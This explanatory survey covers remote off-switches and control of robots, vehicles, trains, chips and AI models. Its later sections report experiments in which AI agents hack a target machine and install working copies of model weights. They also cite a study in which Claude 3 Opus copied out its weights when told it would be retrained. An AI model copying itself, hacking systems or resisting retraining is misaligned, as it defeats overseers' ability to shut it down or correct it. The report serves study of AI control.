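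The main computer can also check the other parts' keys when the machine starts. It sends each part a random number, and the part signs it with its device key. If the signature doesn't match a part on the main computer's list, the machine stays off. Repairers call this parts pairing, and they dislike it because they need the maker's permission to add a replacement to the list. A simpler version compares serial numbers, which a counterfeit part can copy.

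Commands to the motors need a faster check, because a controller may receive a thousand of them every second. One method gives the main computer and the controller a shared secret key, $k$. With each command $c$, the main computer sends a counter $n$ and a short code

$$t=\mathrm{MAC}_k(c,n),$$

which only a holder of $k$ can calculate. The controller repeats the calculation and ignores the command if its result differs from $t$. Because $n$ rises every time, an attacker cannot record an old command and play it again. People loosely call these signed commands.

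Some robots on sale have lacked this protection. NIST's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists "missing authentication for critical function" in the Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree.

An owner can get around all these checks by replacing the electronics, since a motor responds to any current that reaches it. In 2025 Tom's Hardware described an engineer who had blocked his robot vacuum from sending data to its maker. The vacuum stopped working, and in its logs he found a command timestamped at the moment it stopped. He eventually got it running offline with his own hardware and programs.

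Doing the same to a combine harvester would take far more work, and the thief would have to rewire each harvester separately, whereas someone who extracts a model's weights from one chip can give them to everybody. If the thief finds a way round the lock that needs only software, the harvesters lose this protection.

### On board or on a server

The maker also chooses where the controlling model runs. The program that keeps a walking robot balanced has to run on board, because a reply from a data centre may arrive too late. Conversation and planning can tolerate a delay, so they can run on the maker's servers, where the maker can stop them without building a lock into the robot.

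Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, did 90% of its computing on board, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*. But its conversation depended on a language model in the cloud. When its maker, Embodied, ran out of money in December 2024, the company warned in its *Closing FAQs* that Moxie would lose all its interactive functions within days and that nobody could replicate the cloud services locally.

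That month, Embodied announced that it planned to offer a local replacement after all, a server program that owners could run on a computer at home, AppleInsider reported. The company then published the program as OpenMoxie. Owners had to install the robot's final update first, according to *OpenMoxie Release*, because Embodied would close its own servers by 30 January 2025. After that date, a Moxie without the update would stop working.

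The owners kept their robots running only because Embodied spent some of its last weeks helping them. If the company had closed without publishing anything, the owners would have had to break into the robots' software to connect them to a different server.

In April 2026 Italy's competition authority was investigating the German company Vorwerk over Neato robot vacuums, according to the OECD's *Vorwerk Investigated for Disabling AI Services in Neato Robot Vacuums* (2026). Customers had complained that Vorwerk switched off the smart services, which left the vacuums largely unusable.

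### The harvesters taken from Melitopol

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a John Deere dealership called Agrotek, taking 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. They drove some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. In CNN's *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a local contact said that the harvesters had been locked remotely, so the thieves could not turn them on. GPS tracked the machines to a village near Grozny, their last recorded position.

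The account comes only from that one contact, whom CNN left unnamed for safety reasons. Who locked the machines is also unclear. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credited the dealership, but The Drive noted that the reports did not identify anyone. Deere can control some functions of its machines wirelessly, so the dealer may have acted alone or asked Deere to do it.

A remote lock of this kind depends on the machine's wireless connection. If the harvesters didn't also need regular permission to start, the thieves could have kept them running by disconnecting the antennas before the command arrived, but they apparently did not think of this. The contact said the thieves had since found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the thieves could still sell the machines for parts. CNN did not report whether the consultants succeeded.

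### The trains that would not leave the workshop

Trains built by the Polish company Newag stopped working without anybody sending them a command. In 2022 an independent workshop, SPS, was servicing eleven of Newag's Impuls trains for a regional railway in Lower Silesia. It had won the contract with a bid of about $5.5 million, about $750,000 less than Newag's. SPS took the first train apart and put it back together according to the manual. The computer showed that everything was ready, but the motors received no power. The second train had the same problem.

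SPS hired engineers from Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking group. They copied the memory of the on-board computers through a debugging connection and compared working trains with ones that would not run. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) reports that some versions of the software contained the GPS coordinates of rival companies' workshops and disabled a train that had spent at least ten days in one. One version reacted to a component with a new serial number, and another was set to produce a breakdown after a million kilometres.

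The locks seem to have become more selective over time. One of the engineers, Jakub Stępniewicz, said in a talk covered by PC Gamer that a common version locked any train that had gone more than ten days without running at 60 km/h for at least three minutes. This also locked trains that were simply idle. According to Stępniewicz, the manufacturer then raised the limit to 21 days and added the workshop locations.

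Another train reported a false compressor fault whenever the date met three conditions:

$$\text{day}\ge 21,\quad \text{month}\ge 11,\quad \text{year}\ge 2021.$$

The programmer probably wanted the train to fail from 21 November 2021 onwards, around the time of its scheduled maintenance. But the rule tests the day and month separately, so it applies only in the last days of November and December. The train was in the workshop on those days in 2021 and returned to work in January, when the rule no longer applied. It broke down on 21 November 2022.

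On some trains, a hidden sequence of button presses in the driver's cab also released the lock. A software update removed this option after the press reported that SPS had got a train running, but by then Dragon Sector had found another way. *Newag admits*, a 2024 article by the journalist Michał Woźniak, explains that the engineers changed values in the memory that stores the computer's settings and left the program alone. A modified program would have needed a new certification before the train could legally run on public tracks.

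The locking code therefore remained in the repaired trains. The engineers could not fix the train that had the date rule, because that rule did not depend on a stored setting. They did build a tool that released the other locks, and it got trains running again for several other operators. The locks were easy to release in bulk because the trains' computers did not require settings to be signed. The engineers examined 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24 of them.

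Newag denies putting the locks there and calls the accusation absurd, arguing that maintenance is only about 5% of its business and that it needs a reputation for reliable trains (Newag, 2025). That is a fair point about motive, but it doesn't explain the coordinates in the software. Poland's national computer emergency team judged the engineers' conclusions trustworthy. Newag had also suggested that the engineers might have added the code themselves, but it acknowledges in its lawsuit against them that they installed no modified software.

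### The buses in a Norwegian mountain

Oslo's public transport operator, Ruter, checked whether manufacturers could disable its buses remotely before any had done so. In August 2025 it tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain, where no outside signals could reach them. The Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, but the VDL bus could not. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* says Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power controls through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

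No one stopped a bus remotely in these tests, and the access does not allow anyone to drive one. The Danish operator Movia told the Associated Press that the findings showed neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. Movia also relayed the Norwegian advisers' view that the problem affects all vehicles with this kind of electronics, whichever country they come from (Associated Press, *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback*, 2025).

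Yutong replied that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they cover comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control, according to Sustainable Bus's *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. That may be an accurate account of its practice, but Ruter was asking what the connection makes possible, and a maker could abandon its practice during a political crisis.

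The operator, Ruter, can isolate the bus without Yutong's help because the bus has a single connection between the outside world and its critical functions. Ruter is also building firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals, which would let Ruter see updates before they reach the bus. It wants to act soon because the next generation of buses will have more closely integrated systems and be harder to secure. An operator that filters the maker's messages can also block a legitimate stop command or delay an urgent security fix.

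In a May 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, Britain's transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, said that England had just over 600 Yutong buses and that the required procedure was to update them in a workshop, not remotely. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises the letter, which also cites two United Nations regulations, recently adopted by Britain, that require vehicle manufacturers to manage cyber risks and software updates. Updating buses in a workshop gives a remote attacker less opportunity, but it is a slow way to withdraw dangerous software from several hundred buses.

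### A stop button that works without the software

Industrial robots have a much older off-switch, which needs no network or key. In its simplest form, the red emergency-stop button sits in an electrical circuit that holds the motors' power switches closed. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, as does a broken wire. The switches then spring open and cut power to the motors, whatever commands the control program is sending. The brakes need electricity to stay released, so they clamp at the same moment.

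The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, requires an emergency stop that overrides the robot's other controls. A more general standard, ISO 13850, allows the stop either to cut power immediately or to bring the machine to a controlled stop first. The stop must remain in force until a person resets it, and resetting must not by itself start the machine. Many newer robots connect the button to a separate safety controller that runs its own certified software, so the program that moves the arm still cannot affect whether the arm stops.

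That separation is important because an intruder can change software, and a safety limit that exists only in the control program fails when the program does. Fortune (2017) reported that the security company IOActive had remotely hacked the control software of Universal Robots' machines, which work beside people without a cage, and disabled key safety features. 404 Media reported that the software in the locked Polish trains had also altered an "emergency stop" signal.

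An emergency stop button protects people who are close enough to press it. For mobile robots, engineers use wireless versions that send a continuous signal, and the robot halts when the signal stops, much as a chip halts when its licence expires. But a sudden halt can be dangerous. A two-legged robot that loses power may drop its load or fall on someone. It therefore needs to lower itself before the power is cut, and it depends on its software to do that.

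### When someone else finds the switch

A maker's remote access to its machines may also let others in. In 2026 Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, took control of a Yarbo robot lawnmower in the United States. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) says the mower nearly ran over an editor of The Verge, a technology news site, but the editor calls it "the robot lawn mower that ran me over" in Hollister (2026), *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*.

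Yarbo had deliberately built in the remote access and controlled it, but a stranger was able to use it. After the demonstration, Yarbo promised to remove the access and let customers decide whether to install such a feature. Only Yarbo could remove it from every mower at once.

Makris had earlier found a similar backdoor in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, says the backdoor gave complete remote control of the robot to the manufacturer and anyone else with the right key. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Unitree said that hackers had obtained the management key for its remote-access service and that it had shut the service down. The company added that such services were common in robots on the market.

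Makris said in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* that a later flaw in Unitree's robots could let one infected robot infect others over Bluetooth, without the internet. An attacker could also stop the owner from installing new firmware, the usual repair.

People can sometimes gain access to other people's robots without being experts. In February 2026, a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, used an AI coding assistant to work out how his new DJI vacuum communicated so that he could steer it with a PlayStation controller. He accidentally gained access to thousands of other people's vacuums (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*).

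Makers can reduce this risk by giving every machine its own key, so that one leaked key does not expose the whole fleet. They can also build a remote channel that accepts only a stop command. A hijacker could still use that channel to strand a city's buses, but not to drive a mower at someone.

### Proving what may command a weapon

Governments negotiating limits on military AI may agree that only a human can order a drone to fire, but no army will show its rivals all of the drone's software. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests inspecting only the parts that could break the agreement.

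The drone's designers would put the weapons-release system in a "verification zone", where inspectors can examine the code and hardware. Everything else could stay secret in "quarantine zones", and the inspectors would assume that these zones contain AI. The inspectors would then trace where the weapons system gets its instructions. If an order to fire could come from a quarantine zone, the drone would fail the inspection.

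To pass, the designers could leave out any physical connection between the zones, or route all instructions through a "verification checkpoint", a short program that checks the source of each instruction and blocks those without authorisation. The checkpoint might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but reject an order from the same AI to fire. Like a motor controller that accepts only signed commands, it would work without anyone having to understand the model that sent the order.

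A checkpoint can show that an order came from the operator's console, but not that a person made the decision. If an AI system could operate the console, the inspectors would have to examine that too. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide easily, and that routing instructions through one point might slow them down.

A less intrusive inspection would look for AI chips. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a first pass, because ordinary processors can run AI too, and a small drone may need nothing faster.

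The owner could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. To detect this, the inspectors could keep a fingerprint of the approved code, which does not reveal the code itself, and compare it with a fingerprint of the drone's software at the next visit. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device on the drone that periodically calculates the fingerprint and broadcasts it. A dishonest owner might show that device the approved code while running something else, so the device would need the protections of remote attestation.

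Another proposal is a sensor that learns the normal pattern of the faint radio emissions from the drone's electronics. In research funded by the US military, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers also change the emissions, and engineers would have to distinguish those effects from those of a forbidden update. The sensor would warn inspectors of a change but could not stop the drone.

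### Safety, repair and the choice of who holds the key

Manufacturers have good reasons to control what runs on a heavy machine, because a badly modified robot can injure someone and counterfeit brakes can fail. After Dragon Sector unlocked the trains, Newag demanded that operators take them out of service, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked*. Railways require certification for changes to control software, so the engineers limited their repairs.

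But the same locks let a maker decide who may repair a machine, and the owner may not know the locks exist. The Impuls manual, at some 20,000 pages, did not mention the "safety system" that Newag blamed for the stoppages. A function that protects passengers should be in the manual, and there is no obvious reason for its code to contain the coordinates of competitors' workshops.

European law gives owners some help. In Top System, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (translate it back into a readable form) to correct errors, including by disabling a function that interferes with the program's operation. In a lawsuit that opened in August 2024 and seeks almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million), Newag argues that the ruling does not protect Dragon Sector because the engineers only changed a setting and repaired no error. Woźniak objects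 that they could hardly have known which setting to change without studying the program.

Even a clear legal right to correct the software would be of little use on a machine with well-designed secure boot, because the machine would reject the corrected program. Dragon Sector succeeded because the trains' computers had an accessible debugging connection and unsigned settings. Closing those gaps would make the trains harder to hijack, but if they had been closed earlier, the trains would have stayed in the workshop. A government that required strong remote off-switches in robots would face the same problem, because the protections that stop thieves from tampering with the software would stop independent repairers equally well.

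The conflict is easier to manage if the maker does not have sole control. An operator such as Ruter could approve each update and have the authority to stop its own buses. A regulator could require makers to disclose every condition that disables a machine and to deposit the repair keys with a third party. Each additional keyholder is another target for thieves, so sharing control suits a railway with a security department better than the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner. For household robots, a physical switch that disconnects remote access would protect the owner from both hijackers and the maker, although it would also let the owner ignore a recall.

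## Open-weight models and copies on other people's computers

A robot's maker can disable its body whichever program is controlling it, but a language model needs only a computer, and its developer has nothing to disable if somebody else owns that computer and has the unencrypted weights. Many AI models have been outside their developers' control in this way since 2023, first because of a leak and later because developers chose to release the weights.

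### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta sent the model files only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. Everyone who downloads a file through BitTorrent also passes pieces of it to others, so there was no central server to close.

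Meta asked websites to remove copies, which made the files harder to find but did not delete them from the computers of people who already had them. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest LLaMA on a laptop by storing most of its weights in about four bits each. Only the licence had restricted the files, and people who had never signed it could ignore it. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

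### The strongest open-weight models in late 2026

The leading open-weight model is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which put the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights, about 43 times as many as the largest LLaMA.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. K3.1 Pro does less well on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they perform in real users' sessions. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (问舟, 2026) reports that it ranked first there among open-weight models but thirteenth overall.

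Estimates of the gap between open and closed models also depend on the test. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and estimates a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the gap that users would notice.

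### How much memory a model needs

Anyone can download K3.1 Pro, but few people own a computer that can run it at a useful speed. The main obstacle is memory. The weights take up

$$\text{gigabytes}=\frac{\text{billions of weights}\times\text{bits per weight}}{8},$$

because a byte is eight bits. Models usually come out of training with 16 bits per weight, and quantisation can reduce that to eight or four, often with little loss of quality.

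| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

Real files are often somewhat larger. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in a 4-bit format, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives its size as about 595 GB, presumably because some weights use more than 4 bits. The computer also needs working memory for each conversation.

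Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory, which is enough to hold the 27-billion-weight model at four bits per weight, barely enough at eight, and too little at 16. An H100 data-centre chip has 80 GB and can hold the same model at 16 bits. A trillion-weight model at eight bits would need at least 13 H100s, or four newer accelerators with 288 GB each.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, is the same size as K3.1 Pro, and several companies have published instructions for running it. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, says the model runs on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, eight of AMD's MI355X chips, or at least 16 of Nvidia's slightly older B200s. AMD has its own guide for the MI355X. The cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s for $64 an hour and got its first answers eleven minutes after starting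 the software. A separate vLLM guide, *Kimi-K3*, covers running a 1.49 TB version of the weights on four Huawei Atlas 800 A3 servers.

Kimi K3 runs on chips from two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, and one Chinese company, Huawei. If the US government somehow disabled every Nvidia and AMD accelerator in the world, the model would still run on Huawei's.

### How long size keeps a model in the data centre

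A server with eight of the latest accelerators costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and only a few companies make the chips. Compute governance can restrict the use of finished models because this hardware is scarce. A government cannot find every copy of a 1.5 TB file, but it has some chance of finding the machines that can run it. Most people would have to rent those machines, and the rental company can cut them off.

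Running Kimi K3 for a day costs about $1,500 at Hyperstack's price. A small company or a criminal gang can afford that, so money alone is a weak barrier.

Cheaper hardware can also run large open-weight models, though more slowly. Willison (2025) reported in November that the developer Awni Hannun had run Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. It produced about 15 tokens per second, fast enough for a conversation.

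Someone whose computer has even less memory could keep the weights on a solid-state drive and read them as needed. K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 104 billion of its weights for each token, or 52 GB at four bits per weight. A drive that reads 10 GB per second would take about five seconds to read them, so an answer of 500 tokens would take more than 40 minutes. Keeping the most used weights in memory would shorten this, but the model would still be too slow for most purposes.

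Hardware restrictions also become less effective as small models improve. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the true lag may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. If the estimate still holds, abilities that require a data centre today will be available on a gaming card in about a year.

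The largest models of the day may always need scarce chips, but if a government is worried about a particular ability, such as designing a cyberattack, restricting those chips only delays its spread. Once a model with 27 billion weights has that ability, it can run on hardware found in millions of homes.

### What a shutdown could still reach

If Moonshot decided that K3.1 Pro was too dangerous to use, it could close its own service, take down the model's files and stop publishing improvements. It could also ask other companies to stop hosting it.

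That request would matter because many people who use open-weight models never download them. Three days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had too few computers to meet demand. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that releasing the weights allows other organisations to host the model. Customers on OpenRouter, which gives access to many hosted models, used 119.1 trillion tokens from Chinese models in one week in November, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). A government could stop much of this use by ordering the hosts under its authority to withdraw a model, although hosts in other countries could keep offering it.

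China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight models. There are far fewer private copies than that, because download counts usually include repeat downloads by the same machines, but nobody has a list of who holds them. The AI Kill Switch Act does not clearly cover these copies.

A developer that cannot recall a model has to make it safe before release. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights. This safeguard should last longer than training a model to refuse, because the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal. But anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power can teach the model what its developer left out, and the developer cannot prevent this or know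 about it.

### Experiments on models that copy themselves

In all these cases, people do the copying. If an AI agent could copy a model to new computers by itself, stopping it would require finding computers that no person had chosen.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tests the skills this would take. It divides the job into obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, setting them up on new computers, and staying there. The best-known result is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, as recounted by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The score gives credit if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, $p$, then

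$$1-(1-p)^{10}=0.5$$

gives $p\approx 0.067$, so a model that fails 14 times out of 15 on a task can still reach 50%. RepliBench also tests the skills separately, and an agent that can do each step some of the time will complete the whole sequence much less often.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They gave an agent control of a computer that held a model's weights, and named a second computer they had deliberately made easy to break into. With a single instruction and no further help, the agent had to break into the second computer and install a working copy of the model there, along with the software that lets it act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

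Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights were on their developers' servers, so Air and colleagues had them copy Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

| Model doing the copying | Weights copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
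| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

The largest Qwen model ran on two H100s, which Air and colleagues price at $5 to $8 an hour. The two smaller ones each ran on a single A100, an older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

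Opus 4 got into the target in all 36 runs but copied the weights in only eight. Opus 4.6, which came nine months later, copied them in 35 and got a working model in 29. It had improved at moving a very large file and setting up the software to run it, not at hacking. These are routine tasks that developers want their models to do well.

The equal scores for Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 are weak evidence that small open models have caught up. With 36 runs, a result of 33% is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 50%. GPT-5.4 also had to move a file more than twice as large as the one Qwen3.6-27B moved, and it used different agent software.

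### From one copy to the next

Air and colleagues then checked whether a copy could make another copy. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, although the targets also differed. In a separate demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with one instruction. It installed a copy in the United States, which installed one in Finland, which installed one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped the experiment.

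A simple model shows why such a population is harder to shut down than a hosted service. Suppose that in each round a fraction $p$ of the copies make one new copy, and defenders then remove a fraction $r$ of the total. The number of copies is multiplied by

$$(1+p)(1-r)$$

each round, so it falls only if $r>p/(1+p)$. With $p=0.33$, defenders would have to remove a quarter of all copies every round. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes in the experiments, whereas companies typically take about ten days to detect an intruder, by a 2024 estimate that Air and colleagues cite.

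This model unrealistically assumes that every copy always has a suitable new target. The experiments provided a named target with enough GPU memory. Few internet-connected servers have suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think finding ones that are also poorly protected is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The need for GPU memory therefore limits where an AI model can spread as well as who can run it.

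The targets also had none of the defences that a well-run company uses. This limitation may matter less for newer models, since OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, which had real defences, two months after the study. But nobody has publicly shown an agent getting past such defences and then installing a copy of a model.

All these agents were following instructions, so the study measured ability rather than inclination. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as success rates on its tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In an earlier experiment, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, but only after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. However, a person who wanted self-spreading copies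 could instruct a model to make them. The Qwen models often refused the task, but this depended on how the researchers worded it, and further training can remove refusals altogether.

If Anthropic found Opus 4.6 installing copies of Qwen on other computers, it could halt Opus on its own servers at once, but the Qwen copies already installed would keep running. Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. An agent can do this with any open-weight model, without stealing anything from its own developer.

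### Options against an AI on many computers

Ordinary measures might be enough against a modest number of copies. Cloud companies could close accounts, owners could wipe infected servers, and police could seize machines. All of these require knowing where the copy is, and most require the cooperation of the country it is in. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

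*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers what a government could do if these measures failed and the AI posed an imminent catastrophic threat. It examines three options that a government could in principle carry out quickly and alone: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised "tool AI" to fight the rogue system. None of them is reliable, according to the summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

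A government would create the electromagnetic pulse by exploding a nuclear weapon high above the ground. The pulse can damage electronics and power grids over a very large area, but the government could not limit the damage to computers running a particular model. Hospitals and water systems would lose power, while a shielded data centre with its own generators might keep working. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosion for the start of a war and retaliate.

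The internet has no central switch, so shutting it down would require thousands of network operators in many countries to act together. The shutdown would do enormous economic damage. It would stop copies from spreading or coordinating online, but a copy that was already running would keep running, because it needs no connection. The people trying to find the copies would also lose their own communications.

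A tool AI could be more selective. But it would have to break into any computer whose owner was unwilling to remove a copy or unaware of it, and a mistake could disable unrelated systems. Its operators would also need a reliable way to stop it, or they could end up with a second AI they could not reliably shut down.

### The case for open weights

Open-weight models are hard to shut down, which is also a main reason people want them. A hospital that runs a downloaded model keeps it even if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or is ordered by the US government to cut off access. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) noted that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 a month after Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models became unavailable. The June order targeted foreign nationals, so organisations outside the United States had particular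 reason to want a model that the US government could not withdraw. They do not depend on the Chinese government for access to a downloaded model either.

Open weights also let users keep confidential data on their own machines and adapt the model to their needs, as AI Singapore did when it built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly. Developers of closed models also have to compete with open ones on price. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 cost a third as much to use as Claude Fable 5. Xinhua and People's Daily are Chinese state media with an interest in promoting these models, but American companies make much the same case. In 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred others signed an open letter supporting open weights.

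Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open-weight models as the only AI that a user can truly own. The post takes no position on whether governments should allow them, but argues against spending political effort on a ban now. It predicts that closed models will stay about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn of a danger and prepare defences. It also predicts that criminals will cause smaller disasters before large ones, and that governments will react strongly to the first one.

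The weak point in this argument is that private copies of the model that caused the first disaster would remain after a ban. The ban would only prevent new releases and stop law-abiding companies from hosting old models. The argument still works if danger grows gradually, because the ban would then come before the far more dangerous models were released. But if one release is extremely dangerous when earlier ones were only mildly so, a later ban cannot undo it. The post acknowledges a version of this risk for biological weapons, where attacks are so rare that AI might advance a long way between one attempt and the next.

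Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, has said that it supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. Releasing only such models would preserve most of the benefits, since a hospital summarising its records does not need a model that can break into other companies' servers. But someone has to judge which capabilities are dangerous before release, and people will keep adding to the model afterwards.

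The owner of a copy may not need anyone's permission to run the model, but still depends on accelerators from a handful of companies. If those companies sold chips that needed a licence to keep working, whoever issued the licences could stop every model running on those chips by withholding them.

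## Graphics chips told to slow one kind of work: Nvidia's mining limiter and proposals for AI

Switching off a whole chip to stop an AI model also stops any other work the chip was doing, such as weather forecasting or film rendering. A more selective chip would slow only the unwanted program. Nobody sells an AI accelerator that does this, but from February 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards designed to run games at full speed and mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at half speed. By May 2022 miners had removed the limit from most of them.

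### How the cards recognised mining

Mining meant repeating a fixed calculation, called Ethash, with different numbers until one gave a small enough result. The more attempts a card made per second (its hash rate), the more it earned. In early 2021, Nvidia's RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021). Miners bought cards by the pallet, which left stores without stock for gamers.

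NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced a remedy for its next card, the RTX 3060. The card's driver, the program through which a computer controls it, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. Nvidia did not say which attributes, but Ethash is fairly easy to recognise. Each attempt reads 64 blocks of 128 bytes from scattered places in a data set of several gigabytes, so a card making $R$ attempts per second reads

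$$64\times 128\times R = 8192\,R$$

bytes per second. At 116 million attempts, that is about 950 gigabytes per second, roughly the most that the memory of a top gaming card could then deliver. Few games would produce such a pattern for hours on end. Miners could not disguise the calculation by changing it, because the rest of the network would have rejected their results.

The limiter slowed mining only for cryptocurrencies that use Ethash or closely related algorithms, as ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* pointed out. Peddie wrote in *Nvidia takes steps to protect gaming business* that it worked by slowing the clocks of the chip and its memory.

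Smith and Cutress doubted that the limiter would last. If the block was in the driver, miners would need to crack only one driver to unlock every RTX 3060. Nvidia replied that the limiter didn't depend on the driver alone. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes the company describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. Nvidia never explained the handshake in detail, but the handshake relied on digital signatures, so a driver edited by a miner would fail the check.

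### The driver of March 2021

In early March, reports spread that Chinese miners had broken the limiter. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* reported that none of the miners and pool operators interviewed had seen a working method. About a week later, Nvidia accidentally removed the limit.

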